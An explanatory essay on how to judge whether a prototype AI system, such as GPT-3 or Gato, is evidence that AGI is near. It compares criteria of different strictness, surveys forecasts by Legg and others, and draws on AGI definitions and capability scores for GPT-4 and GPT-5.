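# Deciding When a Prototype AI System Counts as Evidence That Artificial General Intelligence Is Near

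## What a harbinger of AGI is, and how the dispute over the word arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does only one kind of work, so a program that beats every human at chess cannot summarise a contract. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Some researchers think early forms of it already exist, while others doubt that present methods will ever produce it, so each impressive new system restarts the argument about whether AGI is close.

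A harbinger of AGI is a system or event that is evidence of AGI approaching, whether or not the public sees it that way. Nobody has settled how strong the evidence must be, and most of the dispute over the word comes from this. The usual candidate is a prototype, meaning a working but incomplete system that somebody offers as an early form of a later technology. A familiar example is the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. Its longest flight on the first day lasted under a minute, but it had wings, an engine and a way of steering, and much of what followed improved on those. People who ask whether an AI system is a harbinger are often asking whether it is an early form of AGI in the way that aeroplane was an early form of the airliner.

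Whether a prototype counts as evidence that AGI is near matters because the answer should change a forecast. Forecasters give either the probability of an event by a certain date or a median year, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In a discussion under *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one participant put about 20% on AI systems speeding up the labour of AI research tenfold by January 2027, a milestone short of AGI. When early results from the language model GPT-3 circulated in 2020, one commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reported going from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Results from a single system had moved that commenter's median from about 2060 to about 2030.

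GPT-3 was an unlikely system to have that effect, because it was trained only to predict how a piece of text will continue. Its developer, OpenAI, published the paper describing it on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was essentially a larger version of its predecessor, GPT-2. A contributor to the essay collection *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* acknowledged this but still ranked it among the most interesting and important AI systems. The surprise was how much else it could do as a result of learning to predict text. anhinga-anhinga (2021), in *9 months since GPT-3 revolution*, highlighted its ability to guess a correct piece of computer code from a description in ordinary language.

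### The exchange of 2020

That summer the alignment researcher Alex Turner posted interviews in which he gave GPT-3 physics puzzles (*To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, 2020). Two commenters on the post began by discussing reasoning and ended up discussing the meaning of "harbinger". One, here called "the lenient commenter", had a low bar for the word, and the other, "the strict commenter", had a high one.

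The strict commenter opened with the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950: a judge chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. By the account in Communications of the ACM, Turing's suggested bar was that 30% of judges should be unable to tell after five minutes. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, cleared that bar in 2014 by fooling 10 judges out of 30, and AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. The strict commenter therefore wanted competent judges, who would ask adversarial questions and so weed out the Goostmans. To anyone who thought GPT-3 could already reason, the strict commenter had a challenge: if it can recognise patterns and reason as well, what is still missing, and why isn't it an AGI? (Another reader replied with crows, which also recognise patterns and reason but have no civilisation. A system can reason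 at a subhuman level.)

The lenient commenter objected that by the time an AI passes that test it is far too late, because people need to have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, before then. The strict commenter agreed that nobody should wait, but suggested that they really differed because the lenient commenter was treating GPT-3 as a fire alarm for AGI. In the strict commenter's view, no fire alarm would ever come, and people should get on with alignment work regardless.

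In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "fire alarm" to mean an event after which everyone knows that everyone knows AGI is near. Acting on that knowledge is then socially safe or, as Katja Grace (2021) explains the idea, acceptable instead of embarrassing. A fire alarm need not be good evidence. Yudkowsky points out that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm.

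The lenient commenter accepted the correction and distinguished a fire alarm from a harbinger. If a fire alarm is something that makes the general public comfortable with strong countermeasures, the commenter said, then GPT-3 was not one and there never would be one. But GPT-3 was somewhat strong evidence that AGI might happen in the next few years, and the commenter proposed calling such evidence a harbinger, which would be the smoke in Yudkowsky's analogy. The commenter then asked whether the strict commenter thought GPT-3 was a harbinger.

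The strict commenter answered no, and said that perhaps nothing ever would be a harbinger, at least to the public. An AI that passed the Turing test with competent judges wouldn't count either, because it would be "the real deal". A harbinger must therefore also be distinguished from AGI itself, though in practice the boundary is less clear than the remark suggests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations; they took the real people for human in 67%. Few concluded that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, argued that few people in AI take the test seriously and that few should. The commenter could fairly reply that they had a more thorough test in mind than a five-minute chat, but someone whose only written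 criterion for AGI was "passes the Turing test" would now have to call GPT-4.5 an AGI.

When pressed further, the strict commenter defined a harbinger as "a prototype that clearly shows no more conceptual breakthroughs are needed for AGI". A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that AGI needs and that would not come from applying more computing power, data or engineering to known methods.

The strict commenter reached that definition by first noting that humans and evolution already supply an existence proof for AGI. Human brains did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering but can do both, so general intelligence is possible and can arise without being a target of natural selection. A harbinger must therefore do more than show that general intelligence can exist, or every living person would be one. Human brains would exist whether AGI was five years away or five hundred, so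 their existence doesn't help predict when it will arrive. Nor does it supply a method, since engineers can't copy a process that ran for hundreds of millions of years without leaving a design to follow. Anyone who already accepts that AGI is possible needs evidence about how much remains to be invented, and a prototype built by people with known methods might provide it.

### One belief, two answers

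After setting this bar, the strict commenter said that AGI was still at least one breakthrough away, and the lenient commenter replied that it probably was. They had just given opposite answers to "is GPT-3 a harbinger?" even though they agreed on the point the definition depends on.

There is no contradiction in that, and some invented numbers make it plain. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance, before seeing GPT-3, that AGI needs no further breakthrough, and raises this to 30% afterwards. Suppose the same person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years if no idea is missing, and 10% if one is, since somebody might find it quickly. Then the chance of AGI within five years was

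0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

before GPT-3, and afterwards it is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

This person still thinks it 70% likely that a breakthrough is missing. GPT-3 fails the strict criterion badly, because a 30% chance that nothing is missing is far from "clearly shows". It has a decent claim to meet the lenient commenter's criterion (hereafter the weak criterion), because the chance of AGI within five years has gone up by more than half. The same person can therefore give either answer without changing their beliefs, depending on which criterion defines "harbinger".

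The strict commenter said they were less sure that a breakthrough was missing than they might have been, because of the position of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom. Sutskever has since given less reason to doubt that a breakthrough is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided the field's recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling up to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He then clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He now runs a company that bets on research, so he isn't neutral, but a forecaster who deferred to him in 2020 should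 presumably defer to him now.

### Whether they differed only over a word

The lenient commenter concluded that the two of them didn't really disagree, and that one just had a lower threshold for evidence. That reading is generous and about half right. A good way to check it is to restate the dispute without the word "harbinger" and see which disagreements remain.

Without the word "harbinger", the strict question becomes whether GPT-3 clearly shows that AGI needs no more breakthroughs. Both commenters say no. The weak question becomes whether GPT-3 is fairly strong evidence that AGI might come within a few years. The lenient commenter says yes. The strict commenter never answered it directly, but did say that GPT-3 didn't stand out from deep learning's other achievements, from AlexNet to AlphaGo (the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016) to OpenAI Five (which beat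 the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019). The strict commenter would probably say no here too, because someone who has already allowed for a run of successes will expect another before long, and an expected success shouldn't change a forecast much.

This disagreement is about GPT-3 itself, so it would remain whatever words people used. anhinga-anhinga also compared the model with AlexNet but reached the opposite conclusion, calling the jump even more significant. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that larger models trained by known methods keep gaining new abilities, based the case on GPT-3's scaling curves and on its meta-learning (picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt), which researchers had not predicted. He also criticized forecasters for having, in his view, no coherent model of which achievements should cause alarm. Another argument is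 that text carries information about almost everything, so a system that predicts text well has to pick up some of it, whereas skill at Go is limited to the board. GPT-3 was also cheap to train. One LessWrong commenter, who expected people to look back on it as AGI's "Wright brothers" moment, cited an estimate of $4.6 million for the training run and reckoned that the largest companies could afford a model a hundred times the size.

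Sceptics at the time replied that doing well at language without (arguably) being able to reason was the same sort of evidence as a computer doing well at chess. GPT-3 kept no memory of past interactions and pursued no goals. A position in between, also voiced on LessWrong, was that GPT-3 was not very scary by itself but was scary as part of a pattern. On that view, the strict commenter was right that GPT-3 belonged in a series but wrong to find this reassuring.

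In hindsight, the lenient commenter looks mostly right that GPT-3 stood out. The general-purpose systems of the following years grew out of its line of work, as larger text predictors with further training, while AlphaGo and OpenAI Five had no direct successors that were as general. But six years later people still argue about whether any system qualifies as AGI, so "the next few years" looks early, though a claim that something *might* happen is hard to refute by waiting.

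The other remaining disagreement is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The lenient commenter reasoned that a fast enough takeoff would have no harbingers, while a slow one would have many, with AI industries growing and advances becoming more and more impressive until full AGI. The strict commenter expected a fast takeoff, and so had a reason to doubt any proposed harbinger before examining it.

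But a fast takeoff doesn't rule out harbingers, because takeoff, as defined, starts at about human level and harbingers come before that. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI that needs three traits, A, B and C, to be fully human-like. The first version has only A. By the time a later version adds B, engineers have probably pushed A past the human level, and when C arrives, A and B are both superhuman. Such a world contains two conspicuous partial prototypes, and then an AGI that is far beyond people in most respects on the day it first matches them in all.

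A sharp boundary between narrow and general intelligence, with little in between, would rule out harbingers. Some people who expect a jump compare AGI to the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or doesn't have, with no slightly worse bomb to serve as a warning. The strict commenter held a similar view, telling another participant that they expected a sharp distinction that any reasonably well-designed test would expose. That belief probably explains more of the disagreement than the definition does. If it is correct, partial systems are weak evidence of how far off AGI is, and the lenient commenter was wrong to be swayed by GPT-3. If intelligence comes in degrees, as the reply about crows implies, the strict commenter is likely to keep dismissing prototypes until AGI is already here.

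The same impasse has come up since. The participant who gave that 20% for a tenfold speed-up of AI research labour was writing to somebody who held that AGI needs breakthroughs, and guessed that even this milestone, if it arrived, wouldn't substantially change the other's view of AGI by 2030. A bigger demonstration doesn't resolve the dispute if the two sides disagree about what demonstrations can show. Before calling a system a harbinger, then, a person has to answer several questions:

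1. What counts as AGI, and does the system already meet that definition?
2. How strong must the evidence be? Is it enough that AGI within a few years becomes noticeably more likely, or must the system clearly show that no new idea is missing?
3. Does AGI still need a conceptual breakthrough, and how sure is the person of that?
4. What did the system do, under what conditions, and was it more than earlier successes had already led people to expect?
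5. Would AGI have partial prototypes at all, or would it arrive without them?
6. How far should the forecast move, and what should anyone do differently as a result?

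## Choosing how strict the criterion should be

The weak and strict criteria from the 2020 exchange are two points on a longer scale. From loosest to strictest, a person might call a system a harbinger if:

1. it makes AGI soon more probable, by any amount (the any-evidence criterion);
2. it is fairly strong evidence that AGI might come within a few years (the weak criterion);
3. it combines a stated set of basic abilities in one learned system (an ability list);
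4. it clearly shows that AGI needs no more conceptual breakthroughs (the strict criterion);
5. it is AGI.

Stricter criteria generally produce fewer false alarms but leave less lead time between a warning sign and the event it warns of. The ability list is the hardest criterion to rank by strictness because its difficulty depends on who wrote it. An easy list can include systems that shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

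### The loose end of the scale

Almost any progress satisfies the any-evidence criterion. A cheaper chip or a better exam score is slightly more probable in a world where AGI is near than in one where it isn't, which is all the criterion requires. It would miss very little except a secret project that leaked nothing. But by this standard there has been a harbinger every year since at least AlexNet in 2012, and people learn little about when to act from a warning that comes every year.

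The weak criterion requires enough evidence to change a forecast noticeably, as GPT-3 did for some people in 2020. When it works, it gives a few years' notice. It also produces false alarms. After GPT-3, for example, anyone who took "the next few years" as a firm date for AGI acted too early.

The weak criterion can also miss AGI's approach when progress is smooth. Suppose someone gives AGI within five years a 5% chance, and then ten systems appear, each multiplying the odds by 1.25. The first moves the forecast from 5% to about 6%, too small a change to count as fairly strong evidence. All ten together multiply the odds by about 9.3 and raise the forecast to about 33%. A person who asked whether each new system was a harbinger could correctly answer no ten times while the chance of AGI rose more than sixfold. Assessing a couple of years' systems together, as well as individually, addresses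 this problem.

### Legg's proto-AGI and minimal AGI

The best-known list of abilities comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", that is, by the end of 2019. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones.

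In the same post, Legg left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. By these estimates, a proto-AGI that arrived just before the deadline would have come five to eight years before human-level AGI.

No such prototype had appeared by the deadline. A LessWrong reader who checked at about that time thought that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed separately, but knew of nobody who had tried to combine them. Readers later credited Gato with fulfilling the forecast. Legg's company, DeepMind, announced Gato in May 2022, nearly two and a half years after the deadline. It used a single network to chat, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm. But it did not process sound, so on a literal reading it lacked one item on the list and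 the forecast was off by even more. People can disagree about which system first did everything on the list, partly because Legg didn't say whether controlling a simulated body counts as movement control.

One reader guessed that a serious effort could have produced a qualifying system in 2019. If so, the list partly measured whether anyone had tried to combine the parts. It can miss important systems for the same reason. GPT-3 fails on vision, sound and movement because it handled only text, despite its later influence. The word "basic" leads to false alarms, because a system could have a little of every ability on the list and still be unable to learn a new job.

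Legg suggested a harder milestone in an interview from about the same period, when asked what would put human-level AI within five years. He said "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. Transfer is a better requirement than another basic sense, because applying what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks is part of what makes a system general.

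Legg's more recent term, "minimal AGI", sets a far higher bar than proto-AGI despite the similar name. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. Minimal AGI belongs with the fifth criterion because it already is AGI on the definition used here, whereas proto-AGI was supposed to be a sign that AGI was coming.

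Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a profile that dates the interview to December 2025, notes how little Legg's forecast has moved. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at about 2025 and the expected value at 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. A log-normal curve with that peak and mean has a median of about 2027, so his median has moved by perhaps a year during sixteen years of deep learning. Either the successes came roughly when he expected them, in which case hardly any of them was a harbinger *to him*, or he is slow to revise. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

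### The strict criterion and the "AGI Sputnik"

A system would meet the strict criterion if it had every ingredient of general intelligence in at least crude form, and if more computing power, data or ordinary engineering could fix its remaining faults. This criterion should produce few false alarms, but it is hard to tell whether a system meets it, and the people who build the system are poor judges.

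The word "clearly" in the strict criterion is there to exclude cases like that of Ben Goertzel, who has pursued AGI since the 1990s. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he wrote that if the parts of his CogPrime design worked vaguely as expected, the whole should lead to human-level AGI. His team had implemented perhaps 40% of the design, and he judged the remaining research problems to be tractable and each about the size of a PhD thesis. He estimated that 33 people and $25 million over five years would produce an "AGI toddler", to be taught and developed further. He therefore thought AGI needed funding rather than a breakthrough. He admitted that he could be wrong, and nobody outside the project had a working prototype that would let them check.

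Wealthy people had told Goertzel they respected his project, but they lacked the confidence to fund it. He concluded that he needed an amazing demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik" moment, named after the 1957 Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* traces the term to a 2011 interview, but Goertzel had used it in a blog post in October 2010. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) formally defined it as a technological achievement that makes useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers".

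The term "Sputnik moment" has a definition in a primary source, but it has no fixed place among the five criteria because it depends on how a demonstration affects its audience. That makes it closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than to a harbinger. A system could convince the public while meeting only the loosest criterion, or meet the strict one in a laboratory without the public noticing. Goertzel and Pitt allow for the first possibility, writing that a Sputnik moment might turn out "largely illusory" if severe technical bottlenecks lay between it and human-level AGI.

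### AGI itself, and the "Levels of AGI"

Waiting for AGI itself rules out false alarms only if AGI is well defined. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the internal combustion engine would have fitted that description in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of work. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the same company, says "AGI" has become a term of hype and proposes training a system as one would train a remote call-centre worker, then checking whether it does the job as well as a skilled person.

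People can also fail to recognise AGI when it comes. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny it. His own proposed test is slow because a system must pass every typical human cognitive task, and then teams with full access to its details must search for months without finding a weak point.

With several colleagues, Legg has also worked on replacing the single finish line with a series of steps. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems by whether they are narrow or general and by how well they perform:

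- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. AlphaGo is rated Exceptional, but only as a narrow system. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most tasks, including mathematics.

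"Emerging AGI" describes what a system can do now, although the name sounds like a claim that AGI is on its way. Morris and colleagues deliberately define the levels by capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so an Emerging system might need several more breakthroughs to reach Competent, or none. They think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions of AGI, which puts it at the fifth criterion. "Emerging AGI" is more like a very long ability list.

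Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, so the list of tasks doesn't exist yet. They hesitate to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Ruling out a level is therefore much easier than confirming it, so testers using the scheme are likely to recognise AGI late.

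Later ratings are scarce. The September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level but kept the 2023 ratings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) puts "ChatGPT4.5" at the Emerging level and states that no general system had gone higher. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses a separate three-level scheme and also places the systems of its day on the bottom level, "Embryonic AGI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind follow-up, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It illustrates the method with hypothetical systems and describes existing benchmarks as insufficient for this comparison, especially on metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

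A rating from 2023 shouldn't be used to judge the systems of 2026. Mathematics was an example of weakness in 2023, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts it among the strengths of models like ChatGPT and lists long-term memory and speed as weaknesses. The same paper reports that most experts still class these models as narrow AI, though Morris and colleagues had classed their predecessors as general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to forcing systems into one of these two categories and propose five degrees of breadth instead. Their scale would suit the study of prototypes better, since a prototype may gain breadth for years before anyone agrees that it is general.

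Who sets the criterion also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds Google DeepMind's scheme only partly testable and notes that no fixed procedure governs changes to its levels or benchmarks. Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems in question, but the audit adds that this is not evidence of a strategic motive behind the "Emerging" rating.

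### How takeoff speed changes the lead time

A fast takeoff shortens only the time after AGI, but people who expect one often also expect AI to reach human level abruptly, because they think a small final change can turn a limited system into a general one. Their usual example is evolution, which produced slightly smarter animals for hundreds of millions of years and then produced humans in a comparatively short time. Someone watching those animals would have seen little sign that humans were coming.

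Technology sometimes advances abruptly. AI Impacts, a research project, lists ten events that each advanced some measure of progress by more than a hundred years' worth at its previous rate. These cases make an abrupt arrival of AGI believable, but ten in the whole history of technology are too few to suggest that abrupt arrivals are normal.

Two invented timelines show why the strictness of the criterion matters. In a slow world, one system meets the weak criterion in year 0, another meets the strict criterion in year 7, AGI arrives in year 10, and AI is far beyond people by year 15. In a fast world, a system still meets the weak criterion in year 0 and AGI still arrives in year 10, but the strict criterion is met only six months before AGI, and takeoff lasts six months. In both worlds, a government needs four years to pass a law and set up a body that can enforce it.

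If the government starts at the weak sign, it finishes in year 4 in both worlds. If it waits for the strict sign, it finishes in year 11 in the slow world, a year after AGI but four years before AI is far beyond people. In the fast world it finishes in year 13.5, three years after takeoff has ended. If it waits for AGI itself, it finishes in year 14, which is a year before AI is far beyond people in the slow world but three and a half years after takeoff has ended in the fast one. Legg's months of testing would make little difference in the slow world, but could take up all of a six-month takeoff.

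Someone who means to wait for the sign before acting can therefore use a strict criterion if they expect a slow takeoff, but not if they expect a fast one. The strict commenter of 2020 expected a fast takeoff, and that combination leaves the least time to act.

Lead time can also be short without any jump in the underlying technology. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), Jones used "overhang" for a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody realised it was possible. He worried that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger within months. The larger projects did come, but over years. His argument applies most strongly to the strict criterion, because once companies can see that no idea is missing, they need only money and engineering to build AGI.

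How quickly AI advances after AGI depends partly on how wide the range of human ability is. On the AI Impacts site in 2015, Katja Grace described an argument she called superficially plausible: the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, so the human range must be narrow, which would suggest that AI crosses it quickly. But measured by performance on tasks, the range looks large relative to the space below it. Legg's figure of three to six years between minimal and full AGI fits a wide range better than a narrow one.

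### Whether to set the bar high or low

The argument for a strict criterion starts from AI's long record of premature predictions. The optimism of the field's first decades gave way to a slump, and confident predictions have kept failing since. In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a benign transformation of the world by superhuman AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he was by then saying seven years, with the caveat that his earlier estimate had assumed people really tried. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Elon Musk had promised full self-driving within about a year in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. The same commenter noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was giving the same estimate twenty months later. People who hear enough of these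 predictions stop listening, and they may ignore good evidence when it appears. False alarms also cost money and erode political goodwill.

But almost everything on that record is a promise or a forecast, not a demonstration. Musk did not base his dates on a car that could already drive itself anywhere, so a stricter rule about which demonstrations count would not have stopped him. Even well-calibrated warnings that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years should be followed by AGI in that time only once in every five cases. Forecasters can point to this afterwards only if they stated the probability, and even then it's a partial defence, because listeners tend to hear "might" as "will". The harm from false alarms depends on what people do in response, and preparations that take little effort can be worth making even if many alarms are false.

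People who prefer a lenient criterion worry that a strict one will be met too late or never. It will never be met if the last missing idea first appears in a system that is already AGI, because there will be no prototype before it. Even if a sign that convinces everybody comes before AGI, it may come when political restraint is hardest. Goertzel and Pitt argue that after a Sputnik moment some nations would press ahead while others negotiated, so a ban would be feasible only if the moment proved illusory and progress stalled. Legg similarly feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be secretly panicking and risking an arms race.

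The strict commenter's reply was that nobody has to wait, since alignment work can start today. That is fine for people who are already persuaded. Others need a reason to act before they commit money or votes, as Goertzel's hesitant funders did. (They may have been right to hesitate, which is the strict side's point.)

A lenient criterion makes more sense when being wrong does little harm, especially when revising one's own forecast. Refusing to go from 14% to 22% because a breakthrough is probably still missing would ignore evidence. A strict criterion is better suited to public claims that only engineering work remains, or to measures that would be very expensive if AGI turned out to be decades away. A person can use both if they say which one they mean. The lead times below are rough judgements, and "fast" assumes both an abrupt approach to human level and a short takeoff.

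| Criterion | Lead time before AGI if slow | Lead time before AGI if fast | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any evidence | Decades | Decades, with no hint of when the jump will come | Constant | Almost none |
| Weak criterion | Several years | Several years if partial systems appear; otherwise none | Frequent | Smooth progress in which no single system stands out |
| Ability list | Several years; five to eight in Legg's forecast | Anything from years to none | Many if the abilities are easy | Important systems that lack an item, as GPT-3 did |
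| Strict criterion | A few years, or less if companies rush to scale up | Months or none | Few, mostly from overconfident builders | AGI that arrives together with its last missing idea |
| AGI itself | None, but years before AI is far beyond people | None, and perhaps only months before AI is far beyond people | Few if the definition is good | AGI that people recognise late or deny |

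## Judging whether conceptual breakthroughs are still needed

Applying the strict criterion requires judging whether AGI still needs a conceptual breakthrough. The weak criterion also depends on this judgement, but less so. People's answers differ widely, partly because they disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three grades. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering is incremental. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the work behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as the pretrained Transformer did. (The Transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and most large language models since. "Pretrained" means that developers first train it on a huge body of text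 and adapt it to particular jobs afterwards.)

Business as usual plainly isn't a conceptual breakthrough and a paradigm shift plainly is, but the middle grade is hard to classify. For example, researchers already had both main ingredients of reasoning models, step-by-step answers and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They discovered how far the combination would go, and people will disagree about whether that was a new idea or good engineering.

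Whether a prototype meets the strict criterion can depend on which breakthroughs count as conceptual. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that reaching AGI will take one standard breakthrough plus ordinary work. By their analysis, GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model when they wrote, fails the strict criterion if standard breakthroughs count as conceptual, but could meet it if only paradigm shifts do.

It makes more sense to count modest discoveries as conceptual breakthroughs. A system that meets the strict criterion is supposed to show that reaching AGI takes only more money and effort, and these can't guarantee even a modest discovery by a given date. A rough test is whether any known method makes measurable progress on a gap when people put more resources into it. If one does, the gap probably needs only engineering, and if none does, an idea is probably missing. Neither result is conclusive, because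 progress can level off, and a lack of progress may only mean that nobody has tried very hard.

The size of a breakthrough is also easier to judge afterwards. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and its importance for other tasks became clear over the following years. A system can surprise people without containing a new idea. GPT-3 surprised people more than most systems have, but it was essentially a larger GPT-2.

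### "A Definition of AGI"

A list of what AGI requires helps in judging what is missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from psychology. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could meet this definition and still be unable to do many jobs.

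Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI under their definition. The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for linking things together (a face with a name, or a user with that user's preferences), three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

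The definition describes tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't set fixed questions. Testers use the best tests available at the time and grade the results themselves, so two testers can reach different scores. The advantage is that a company can't raise its score just by training a model on the published questions.

The last column below gives the grade of advance that Khoja and Hiscott expect each gap to need.

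| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Not assessed; already strong |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Business as usual |
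| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Business as usual |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose by 30 points in about 29 months. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores for only these two models.

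The ten individual scores are more informative than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) develops the same objection, that averaging lets strong abilities hide the weak one that limits the whole system. GPT-5's ordinary mean is 5.7 out of 10, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

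### The advance each gap needs

Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, wrote the article with Hiscott to estimate how hard the remaining gaps are to close. They argue from trends for most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of spatial navigation memory, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Those gains didn't require a new paradigm, so more of the same work might close the remaining gaps.

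They also argue that the models' gap in reasoning is partly a gap in vision. Models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, but when testers describe the patterns in words, top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models' reasoning seems to be adequate and their visual perception poor. If so, better vision would raise the scores in two rows of the table. In audio, a small startup's voice models were outperforming those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies had given audio a low priority.

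The argument is weaker for hallucinations and world modelling. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Khoja and Hiscott still expect ordinary engineering to fix this because Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less, approaching the human rate. That is reasonable evidence, though it comes from another company's models and not from a trend across the two they scored. The argument is weaker still for world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical objects behave. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video is physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott write that big improvements from ordinary work "would not surprise" them, but near-chance results are also what we would expect if a conceptual breakthrough were needed. They acknowledge that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks world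 modelling may need more fundamental advances.

Long-term memory storage is the only gap that Khoja and Hiscott say needs a breakthrough. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Developers freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so use doesn't change them, and each new session starts from the same point. A model can keep a long conversation or a whole codebase in its context window (the text it can consider at once), but Khoja and Hiscott don't think this is practical over weeks or months. They guess that the solution is about as big a step as the first reasoning models were, and probably not a paradigm shift.

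Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. A straight line through the two existing totals reaches 95 in about August 2028, close to his 50% date, but two points are weak evidence of a trend.

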